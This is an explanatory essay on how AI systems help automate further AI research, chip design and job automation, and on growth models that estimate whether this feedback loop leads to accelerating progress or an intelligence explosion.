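# How AI systems help automate further tasks: the feedback loop and its size in models of growth and takeoff

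## Tasks, automation and growth: the ideas needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of building AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing training data. Better systems can take over more of this work, which helps produce still better systems. Few people doubt that this feedback loop exists, but they disagree about its size, because two forces work against it. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and people must still do the tasks that machines cannot, which slows progress. Small differences in the assumed strength of these forces determine whether predicted progress fades or keeps getting faster.

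Two estimates from autumn 2026 suggest that it is a close call whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration, and calculates that it requires a one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it suggests that this figure has been rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model, draws its uncertain inputs at random many times, and gets self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the draws. Both results rest on crude data, so a modest correction could change either conclusion.

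### Tasks and the automated share

Economists who study AI and growth often picture production as a list of tasks, the units of work that output requires, such as debugging a program or fitting a pipe. Automation is the switch from people to machines in doing a task. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that is at least 200 years old and runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. In their model, one unit of labour does one unit of any task that people still perform, and one unit of capital (machines, including computers) does one unit of any automated task. The automated share is the fraction of tasks that machines do.

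Suppose a research team has ten equally important tasks and ten people, one to a task. It then rents enough computing power to do the work of forty people, though only on tasks that its software can handle. As the software improves, the team rearranges itself:

| Automated share | Machine effort per automated task (in workers) | People per remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 1.25 |
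| 50% | 8 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 |

As the share of automated tasks rises, the machines are spread over more tasks and the people over fewer. Since people are the scarce input here, the team gains from giving more attention to each task that still needs a person. The gain stops when 80% of tasks are automated. Beyond that point, each automated task would get less effort than each task left to people, and some people would do better to go back and help with the automated tasks. Tadepalli derives this turning point in general as machine effort divided by total effort, which in the example is 40 / (40 + 10). To gain more, the team needs more computing power or software that uses it better.

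Measuring the automated share of a real company or economy is harder, because someone has to decide which tasks to count and how to weight them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, weights each mental task by its economic value in 2020. He counts a task as one AI could "readily" automate only if the switch would be profitable, organisations could complete it within a year, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. This measures potential automation, which can exceed actual automation because slow adoption or regulation can keep people in jobs that machines could do.

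Estimates of how much work AI has automated depend heavily on the measure used. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic has published about its own research. Its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged. By the company's estimate, they "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, while people still set the higher-level directions. Neither figure is quite the automated share in growth models, where people do no part of an automated task, but the second comes closer.

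### How well one input replaces another

How much this machine effort helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Someone with 100 left shoes and one right shoe has only one pair, and more left shoes would not add another, so σ is zero for left and right shoes. For someone who does not care about colour, black pairs and brown pairs replace each other perfectly, and σ is infinite.

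Most inputs fall somewhere between. The usual formula for two equally important tasks, with amounts X₁ and X₂ done of each, is

Y = [½·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output. Let machines do 100 units of the first task while people do 1 unit of the second. With σ at zero, output is 1, as with the shoes. With σ at 0.5 it is 1.98, and however many units the machines add, it never reaches 2. When σ equals 1 the formula turns into a simple product of square roots and gives 10, and with perfect substitutes output is the plain average, 50.5. The important border is at 1. Below it every input is essential, and the scarcest one puts a ceiling on the total. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function.

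There are decent reasons to start with σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, below 1. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth literature, report that it is no greater than 1 today. Aghion and colleagues add a theoretical reason. If σ were above 1 in research, accumulating machines would be enough to send growth to infinity under fairly general conditions, even with no further automation. But today's σ describes only today's machines, and Trammell and Korinek's central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

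### The research production function

Research also consists of tasks, and its output is better technology. Economists summarise the process in a research production function, an equation for the pace of progress. The version that both Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli start from goes back to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold per year. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A improves. R is research effort, from people and machines together.

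The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication. Two teams often work on the same idea, so doubling the effort may less than double the pace of progress, in which case λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) represents diminishing returns to research, meaning that each further improvement tends to need more effort than the last. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data, both of which were large gains that can't be repeated.

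Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β, which makes the drag easier to see. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, then once the technology is twice as good, the same team improves it at half the percentage rate. Getting back to the old rate takes four times the effort. Real industries show the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

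The feedback loop acts through R. With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, growth slows down. If AI does some of the research, a higher A also increases R, which raises the growth rate while β lowers it. Much of the disagreement over the size of the loop is about which of these two effects is stronger. σ also matters, because it determines how much R rises when only some research tasks are automated.

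### Effective compute

AI gets better with more chips and with better algorithms, and it is convenient to have one number for both. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year and that the computing power used to train leading models grows 4 to 5 times. At the lower figure,

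3 × 4 = 12,

so effective compute grows twelvefold in a year. Even with the chips held fixed it would still triple, and a loop that works only through software can therefore turn without a single new factory.

Davidson mostly counts the effective compute used to train a model, since that determines which tasks the model can do. Tadepalli instead counts the effective compute available for running trained models as researchers, which determines how much work they can do.

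Multiplying the two terms makes the strong assumption that a better algorithm is equivalent to more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithms have improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones. If so, no single multiplier fits both. Tadepalli objects to a related practice, adding up all research effort into one total. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli reasonably finds implausible. Similarly, more copies of an AI system help only with the tasks that the system can do.

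### Higher levels and higher growth rates

"AI will speed up the economy" can mean at least three things, with very different effects on output. In the table, output starts at 100 and would normally grow by 2% a year.

| Path | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 2% a year | 122 | 149 | 181 | 221 |
| Higher level: a single gain of 20% in the first decade, then 2% as before | 146 | 178 | 217 | 265 |
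| Higher constant growth rate: 4% a year | 148 | 219 | 324 | 480 |
| Rising growth rate: 2% a year in the first decade, then 4%, 8% and 16% | 122 | 180 | 390 | 1,719 |

After ten years, the single gain and the doubled growth rate look almost the same, and the path that will end up far ahead is still at the baseline. A decade of output data would therefore be a poor guide to which path an economy is on.

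In the research model of Aghion and colleagues, with σ below 1, a single round of automation that then stops raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effort per task grows exponentially and the growth rate is permanently higher. If machines do all the research and their number grows with the economy, the growth rate can keep rising.

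Growth can accelerate in two ways. In the milder case, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In the stronger case, explosive growth in the strict sense, output becomes infinite in finite time. This happens if each doubling of output takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 20 years, the second 10 and the third 5, infinitely many doublings fit within 40 years. An earlier version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* acknowledges that infinite output is physically impossible. The equations can still describe an economy for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. Other authors use "explosive growth" more loosely to mean world output growing by 30% a year, about ten times today's rate.

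### Where the ideas came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good first described the loop, without equations, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is such an activity, it could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent one.

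Zeira (1998) used the task model in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* to explain why some countries stay so much richer than others. He showed that only countries with high productivity adopt inventions that save labour but require more capital, which widens the gap. In Aghion and colleagues' simplified version of the model, output per worker grows at g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. With g at 1% a year, raising α from one third to two thirds lifts growth from 1.5% to 3%. This does not fit the twentieth century, when American growth stayed roughly constant while automation continued.

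Aghion and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Automated goods then become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, which limits automation's effect on growth. They also extended the task model from production to research, which connected Good's idea with ordinary growth theory.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reports that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. He favours the explanation that more ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. That loop ended around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since new ideas and wealth can produce more AI systems even if they no longer produce more people. In the companion *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive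 Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) put the chance of AI-driven growth of 30% a year this century at 10% or more. He admits that the figures for early history are very uncertain, and that many economists credit the acceleration to a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution. His 2023 work simulated how long AI would take to get from readily automating 20% of mental tasks to automating all of them.

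## The routes by which one automated task helps automate the next

In the research equation, better AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. AI also contributes to its own progress by helping engineers design chips, earning money for more chips and data, and doing some of the practical work needed to automate a particular job. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and they add that most technologies arguably have one. The length of each cycle and the steps that machines cannot yet speed up therefore matter more than whether a loop exists.

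### AI research

The shortest loop runs through software. An AI system finds a better algorithm, its developer uses the algorithm to train a more capable model, and that model is then used to search for further improvements.

By May 2025, Google had used its Gemini models to speed up their own training on a small scale. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent of the same name, in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the most promising ones become the starting point for further attempts. The agent made a kernel used in Gemini's training, a small program that does heavily repeated arithmetic on a chip, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also reduced the engineering time for such work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

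Together the two percentages imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that is already 50% efficient can at most double in speed. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as it does with a kernel, and less with the basic design of a model, which takes many resources to test.

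The main delay is the training run. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research institute Forethought estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. On a run of that length, the faster kernel saves about a day. Improving an already trained model, for example by fine-tuning it on new examples, takes much less time.

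### Chip design and manufacture

AI can also improve the chips it runs on, which gives it more computing power. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a system to arrange the components of a chip. In under six hours, it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human designers on power use, performance and area. Google later named the system AlphaChip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the company used it for three generations of its AI chips, called TPUs, and it did layout work in hours that had taken people weeks or months.

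AlphaChip handles one task in chip design, and newer systems help with others. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the coding agent has become a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Google built one of the agent's circuit designs into the silicon. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the Gemini family now improves both its own training software and the chips.

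OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how hard it is to measure AI's contribution. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom and says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time for an advanced chip at two to three years. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months for Jalapeño, because they start from the hiring of the team. OpenAI attributes the speed partly to its models and partly to Broadcom's expertise. It says, for example, that AI helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, so that more computing performance fitted on the chip. Tom's Hardware considers it unclear how extensively the companies used AI, so the nine months can't show how much time AI saved.

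Chip design may soon stop being the slow step. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified an AI chip, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. However, Redwood runs on an FPGA, a ready-made chip with reconfigurable circuits, so the design has not had to go through a factory. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but would need roughly a year to print as many chips as already exist. New manufacturing technology takes months to introduce, and a new factory takes years to build.

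The last of these delays belongs to a separate loop, in which AI increases the number of chips rather than their quality. AI and robots would have to take over mining, construction and factory operations. Current examples cover only small parts of this. For instance, the chip manufacturer Substrate used AlphaEvolve to achieve a several-fold speedup in its software for simulating lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon.

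### Could each loop keep accelerating alone?

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the chance that each of these loops could sustain accelerating progress on its own. They assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Their estimates depend on the returns to research, r, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

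| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | r | Chance of sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a model: about 3 months | About 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and the machines that make them | Updating factories and printing chips: many months | About 4 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Building factories: years | Above 1 | About 80% |

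Past estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. The figure of 1.2 includes an upward adjustment because better software makes models more capable as well as cheaper, and a downward one because computing power for experiments is limited.

Chip technology has a stronger record. Doubling all the inputs to hardware research has recently brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar. The paper assumes that 60% of those inputs are mental work, which AI could supply, and so reduces r from 5 to 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. Some experts believe that today's chip technology is close to fundamental limits, which would lower r further.

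The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if the robots also improve robot technology, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though innovation has so far more than made up for such shortages.

Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and their probabilities are judgements, not calculated results. Their value of r for chips reflects several adjustments, each a guess. The order of the loops is more informative than the exact numbers. The software loop is the fastest but the least likely to sustain acceleration, while the chip production loop is the slowest but the most likely. Even if software alone failed to sustain it, AI progress could still accelerate years later through hardware. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 75% for software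 and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops.

### Revenue

AI companies can also grow by spending their revenue on more chips and data. These let them train better models and run more copies, which bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can work without better algorithms. It can also happen within a single company long before AI visibly affects the whole economy.

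OpenAI says that revenue from better products goes into its next generation of infrastructure. Its agreement with Broadcom, announced before Jalapeño, covers AI chips and networking equipment that would draw 10 gigawatts of power, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the loop is already running. It reports that leading AI companies are increasing their computing power 3- to 4-fold a year and their revenue 4- to 5-fold. If each unit of computing power earns more than before, its revenue can pay for more than its replacement. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chips, since better algorithms and wider adoption have also raised revenue. AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from investors too. That money lets them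 buy chips before earning the money from customers, but investors could stop providing it if the expected revenue doesn't arrive.

A company can rent existing chips quickly, but the industry as a whole has to wait for new chips, data centres and power supplies. Design work on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip began in mid-2024, according to Shan and colleagues, and Tom's Hardware reports that deployment was due to begin in late 2026. OpenAI therefore had to spend money on the chip for more than two years before earning any from it. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the algorithmic one.

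### The work of automating a job

Even a very capable model usually can't take over a job right away. Someone first has to record how experts do the work, build exercises for the model to practise on, write code that connects it to the employer's software and, for physical work, train a robot. If AI can do part of this work, each automated job makes the next one cheaper to automate.

Much of the recent evidence concerns training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks to complete and automatic checks on the results, where a model can learn by trial and error. One might contain an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes an employee of a leading AI company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made himself.

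*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds environments from reusable parts. If a task is impossible, for example because a simulated application lacks a necessary tool, the system repairs the faulty part, which also improves other environments that use it. The system produced 5,465 verified environments covering 223 applications. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%.

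Jiang and colleagues then trained two 27-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model Qwen and tested them on a benchmark called AutomationBench. Qwen3.6 rose from 16.0% to 32.0% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. Qwen3.8 started at 37.6% and reached only 40.3% after learning by trial and error. The models and the training methods both differed, so it is unclear why the second gain was so much smaller. If the gain was smaller because Qwen3.8 was already better, this would be a case of diminishing returns.

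For the feedback loop to close, better models must also build better training environments. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) tests this on a small scale by having a language model redesign the environment in which it trains, work that normally takes considerable expert effort. Training made the model markedly better at diagnosing its own failures, a skill it needs for the next redesign. However, the setting was a grid world, which is much simpler than office work. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes software that adapts existing environments to an agent (a model that acts on its own using tools). Agents trained this way scored up to 9.0 points higher on new tasks, and the gains compounded when the agent and its environment improved in turn.

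Environments made by AI can contain invented facts, or questions that overlap with the tests used to judge the model. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) avoids both problems with fictional worlds generated entirely by fixed rules. Models that learned to search for information in these worlds often did better on newer real-world tests than models trained on real data. Automating environment building this way takes few resources, but a better language model would not improve the rules, so the method doesn't create the same feedback loop.

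An existing model improves by practising in new environments, so one cycle of this loop can take much less time than the three months of a full training run. Gathering data from real work is usually slower, because experts have to spend time demonstrating or correcting the work, and a self-driving car takes an hour to collect an hour of driving experience.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build an economic model of this process. Every time someone or something performs a task, it leaves data, such as call transcripts or legal files, and the data make machines more productive at the task:

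machine productivity = f · D^η

D is the amount of data, f is how useful the data are for that task, and η (eta), between 0 and 1, gives the returns to more data. If η is 0.5, machines need four times as much data to become twice as productive. Machines take over the task once they are cheaper than people. Greater productivity then means the task gets done more often, which produces still more data. People's work also produces data that help train the machines that replace them.

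Machines generate no data from a task until they can do it, so companies pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce or label examples. Farboodi and colleagues regard this as a "cold start" problem that will pass once machines can do the job. They model it by subtracting a fixed amount, C, from the productivity formula, so machines produce nothing until they have enough data. With f at 1 and η at 0.5, doubling C from 10 to 20 raises the data required from 100 units to 400.

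Data from one task can help automate another. A model trained to write emails should also become better at advertising copy, but probably not at mathematical proofs or driving. If chains of such connections join all tasks, automation eventually spreads to practically all of them, though it can be very uneven along the way. A closely connected group of tasks with plenty of data may be automated quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

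The last tasks take a long time to automate. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. For example, it might be 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 1% only after a hundred. People keep these tasks because they do them more cheaply, even where machines could do them. This path is less favourable than one in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Farboodi and colleagues get much faster growth when the economy can keep adding machines. They also make what they admit is a substantial assumption, that a fall in a model's error rate translates directly into economic productivity.

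### A compiler, a chatbot and a coding agent

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a chip can run. Developers can use a compiler to build its next version, which creates a feedback loop, but the new version still does the same task and people still have to think of the improvements. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI research tools similarly, as an ordinary advance like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that some people call any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement "recursive self-improvement", while others require growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. A compiler could meet only the first, loosest definition.

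A call-centre chatbot can help automate further tasks if its operator uses the transcripts to train a better version, or if the AI company that supplies it spends the fees on chips. The transcripts mostly help with similar work, such as answering customers' emails, whereas the fees can pay for progress in any area.

A coding agent writing payroll software for a bank would contribute to AI progress mainly through its subscription fee. The same agent inside an AI company has a much more direct effect, because its code goes into the experiments and training runs that produce the next agent. The software developer Willison (2026) describes how such agents became part of daily work for OpenAI's researchers during the year. According to Toner and colleagues, each new generation of models has also taken on research tasks that previously needed people, so the loop includes more of the research.

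Machines have long helped make other machines. A lathe can cut parts for more lathes, but each one needs an operator, and its profits can't produce more operators. 80,000 Hours points out that the same is true of the whole economy, where companies can reinvest their output in bigger factories but not in a larger human population. AI can also take over some of the operator's and the designer's work, and a company can copy a trained model onto every new chip it buys.

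## When the loop speeds itself up and when it fades

Toner and colleagues quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.

Such a machine could exist and keep designing better ones without causing an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 150. Each later machine also designs a better one, but each gain is half the previous one, so the scores run 175, 187.5 and so on, never reaching 200. The series could also stall because each design takes twice as long as the one before. Good's argument therefore needed a further premise about how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to the claim that fully automating AI research is enough for self-sustaining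 acceleration.

### A research team of fixed size

The research production function makes the missing premise precise. Let S be the level of AI software, and suppose for now that the research team never grows. With suitable units, the size of the team drops out of the equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Dividing by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). Whether it rises or falls as software improves depends only on the sign of β, the diminishing returns to research. If S starts at 1, the solutions are:

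- β above 0: S = (1 + βt)^(1/β), which grows at an ever lower rate
- β equal to 0: S = e^t, which grows at a constant rate
- β below 0: S = (1 − |β|t)^(−1/|β|), which becomes infinite at time 1/|β|

| Time | S with β = 0.5 | S with β = 0 | S with β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

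When β is 0.5, past discoveries help the team add more to S in each period than in the one before, but each addition is a smaller percentage of S. The growth rate stays constant only if β is exactly zero, which would be a coincidence. An explosion requires β to be below zero, so that each percentage gain is easier to find than the last. In real industries, each percentage gain has been harder to find than the last, so a research team of fixed size is unlikely to produce an explosion.

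### Researchers that multiply

Automated researchers change this, because their number grows with S. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Research effort R is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^λ · S^(1−β) = S^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now S^(λ−β). Each time software doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of the remaining improvements divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. When β is positive, as it usually is, this is the same as

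r = λ/β > 1

So an explosion no longer requires research to get easier. It only has to get harder more slowly than the research workforce grows.

This r is the returns to research, and economists can estimate it from the years when people did all the research. If technology grows at a steady rate, R^λ / A^β must be constant, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Therefore, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency grows by 20% a year while effort grows by 10%, r is 2.

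Under the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or equivalently 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes 100 days.

| Doubling of software | Days with r = 0.7 | Days with r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 135 | 85 |
| 3rd | 181 | 73 |
| 4th | 244 | 62 |
| 5th | 328 | 53 |
| 10th | 1,449 | 24 |
| First ten together | 5,350 | 540 |

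If r is 0.7, ten doublings take nearly fifteen years, and the tenth alone takes about four. If r is 1.3, the first ten doublings take a year and a half, and the equation implies infinitely many more in the following four and a half months.

How sharply the doublings lengthen or shorten also depends on λ. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use median assumptions that amount to a λ of 0.3, compared with 1 in the table. Their value is lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and because computing power for experiments stays fixed. With λ at 0.3, the tenth doubling would take 65 days at r = 1.3 and 223 days at r = 0.7. Doublings still get shorter in the first case and longer in the second, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart from the first few doublings.

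Software can't become infinitely good, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling and let r fall by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero there. They guess that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates AI research. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 10 orders of magnitude away, a factor of ten billion, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Software is then only about 46 times better, and progress slows from that point. So even when r starts above 1 and much improvement remains possible, progress may accelerate for only a limited period.

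### One-time speed-ups, spurts and explosions

A one-time speed-up raises the pace of progress once, with no feedback loop to raise it further. Davidson and Houlden separate it from the later acceleration by asking what happens on the day AI takes over all the research. In their scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much mental work. In a simple version of their model, progress becomes about 15 times as fast, because the rest of the gain is lost to duplicated work and the fixed supply of computing power for experiments. Small surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

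A speed-up of this size could matter a lot even if the loop then faded. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the time for the next doubling to about 11 days. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, each doubling then takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and after seven doublings the pace is back to one every three months. But those seven doublings, a 128-fold improvement, take less than eight months, instead of 21 at the original pace.

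The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect involve a feedback loop that weakens. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use 50 units of computing power each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI repeatedly halves the computing power that process uses, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. After three halvings, the process is eight times as efficient, but training overall is only 1.8 times as efficient. It can never become twice as efficient, because the other process still uses 50 units.

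At the start, the improving process accounts for half of the total cost, so a 1% gain in its efficiency makes training about 0.5% more efficient. After its cost has halved three times, it accounts for a ninth of the total, and the same gain makes training only about 0.11% more efficient. Less of each improvement reaches the next model, so the loop weakens even if AI remains as good at improving that process. Progress could pick up again if AI learned to improve the other process too. The loop also weakens when an algorithm is close to its limit, like the kernel that can at most double in speed.

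Definitions differ on how long growth must keep speeding up to count as self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues apply theirs at a single moment, so a growth spurt qualifies while it lasts. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion by what happens as technology improves without limit, which excludes a temporary spurt. Growth can therefore meet the first definition without ever becoming an explosion under the second.

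Explosive growth, in which technology becomes infinite at a finite date, is a stronger condition than accelerating growth. A technology that grew by 10% in one year, 20% in the next, 30% in the year after and so on would accelerate for ever without becoming infinite at any date. In the simple equation with constant λ and β, however, accelerating growth is always explosive, because any r above 1 makes each doubling shorter than the last by the same factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This requires the exponents to stay constant over an enormous range. If they change, the acceleration may be only a temporary growth spurt.

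### Picking the low apples

All these equations summarise the state of technology in a single number, so they don't distinguish software that AI has improved with many small adjustments from equally efficient software that people have improved with a few deep ideas. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) argues that this difference matters for what AI can do next. It represents the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low ones.

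The share of apples still on the tree is

remaining = h·e^(−pH−qM) + (1 − h)·e^(−pH)

H is spending on people and M is spending on agents. People find unpicked apples at rate p, and agents find them at rate q. The share of apples low enough for agents to reach is h. The first term counts these low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

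Suppose half the apples are low and the agent picks ten times as fast as people, with p = 0.1 and q = 1. After spending 5 units on the agent alone, 50.3% of the apples remain, compared with 60.7% after spending the same amount on people. After 20 units, 50% remain with the agent alone, but only 13.5% with people. The plan that needs the least spending uses the agent for the first 2.2 units and people after that. By then the agent has taken eight ninths of the low apples, so running it again would achieve little.

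In standard models, AI that makes researchers more productive raises the rate of progress for as long as they use it. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, a new agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and people then go back to finding the same percentage of the remaining apples per unit of effort as before. Each generation of agents therefore produces a jump in progress rather than a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smoother in practice because companies release AI models often, AI also helps people do their own research, and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

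Some evidence from early 2026 fits this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days or so, it tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that worked, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them novel research. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two contributions from AI systems each cut training time by roughly 1%, by using faster library functions and combining operations on the chip. Muon, a training method invented by people, had cut it by 21%, and several companies have since used Muon in much larger models.

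From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty very loosely estimate that an agent's work on an algorithm is worth between a week and a month of a professional's time. Models have improved since then, so these figures don't describe what agents can do now. But an agent's contribution still depends on what other agents have already done. One agent might replace a person for a week, but two copies of it would not replace two people, because both would find the same improvements. Estimates based on algorithms that only people have worked on will therefore tend to overstate later gains.

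To turn this into a feedback loop, Cunningham and Shetty let the agent grow taller as it picks. Each generation clears every apple within its reach, and the next generation's height depends on the total harvest. Progress without human help is self-sustaining if

(apples within each extra unit of height) × (height gained per apple) > 1

Suppose each extra centimetre of height lets an agent reach three more apples, and each apple adds half a centimetre. After a gain of one centimetre, the next generation grows by 1.5 centimetres and the one after by 2.25, so progress accelerates. If the agent then reaches a sparse stretch with only one apple per centimetre, each gain is half the previous one and the loop fades. People might have to pick the apples in that stretch themselves before the agent could accelerate again. On this view, the strength of the loop depends on where the undiscovered improvements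 are, so steady acceleration so far is weak evidence that it will continue.

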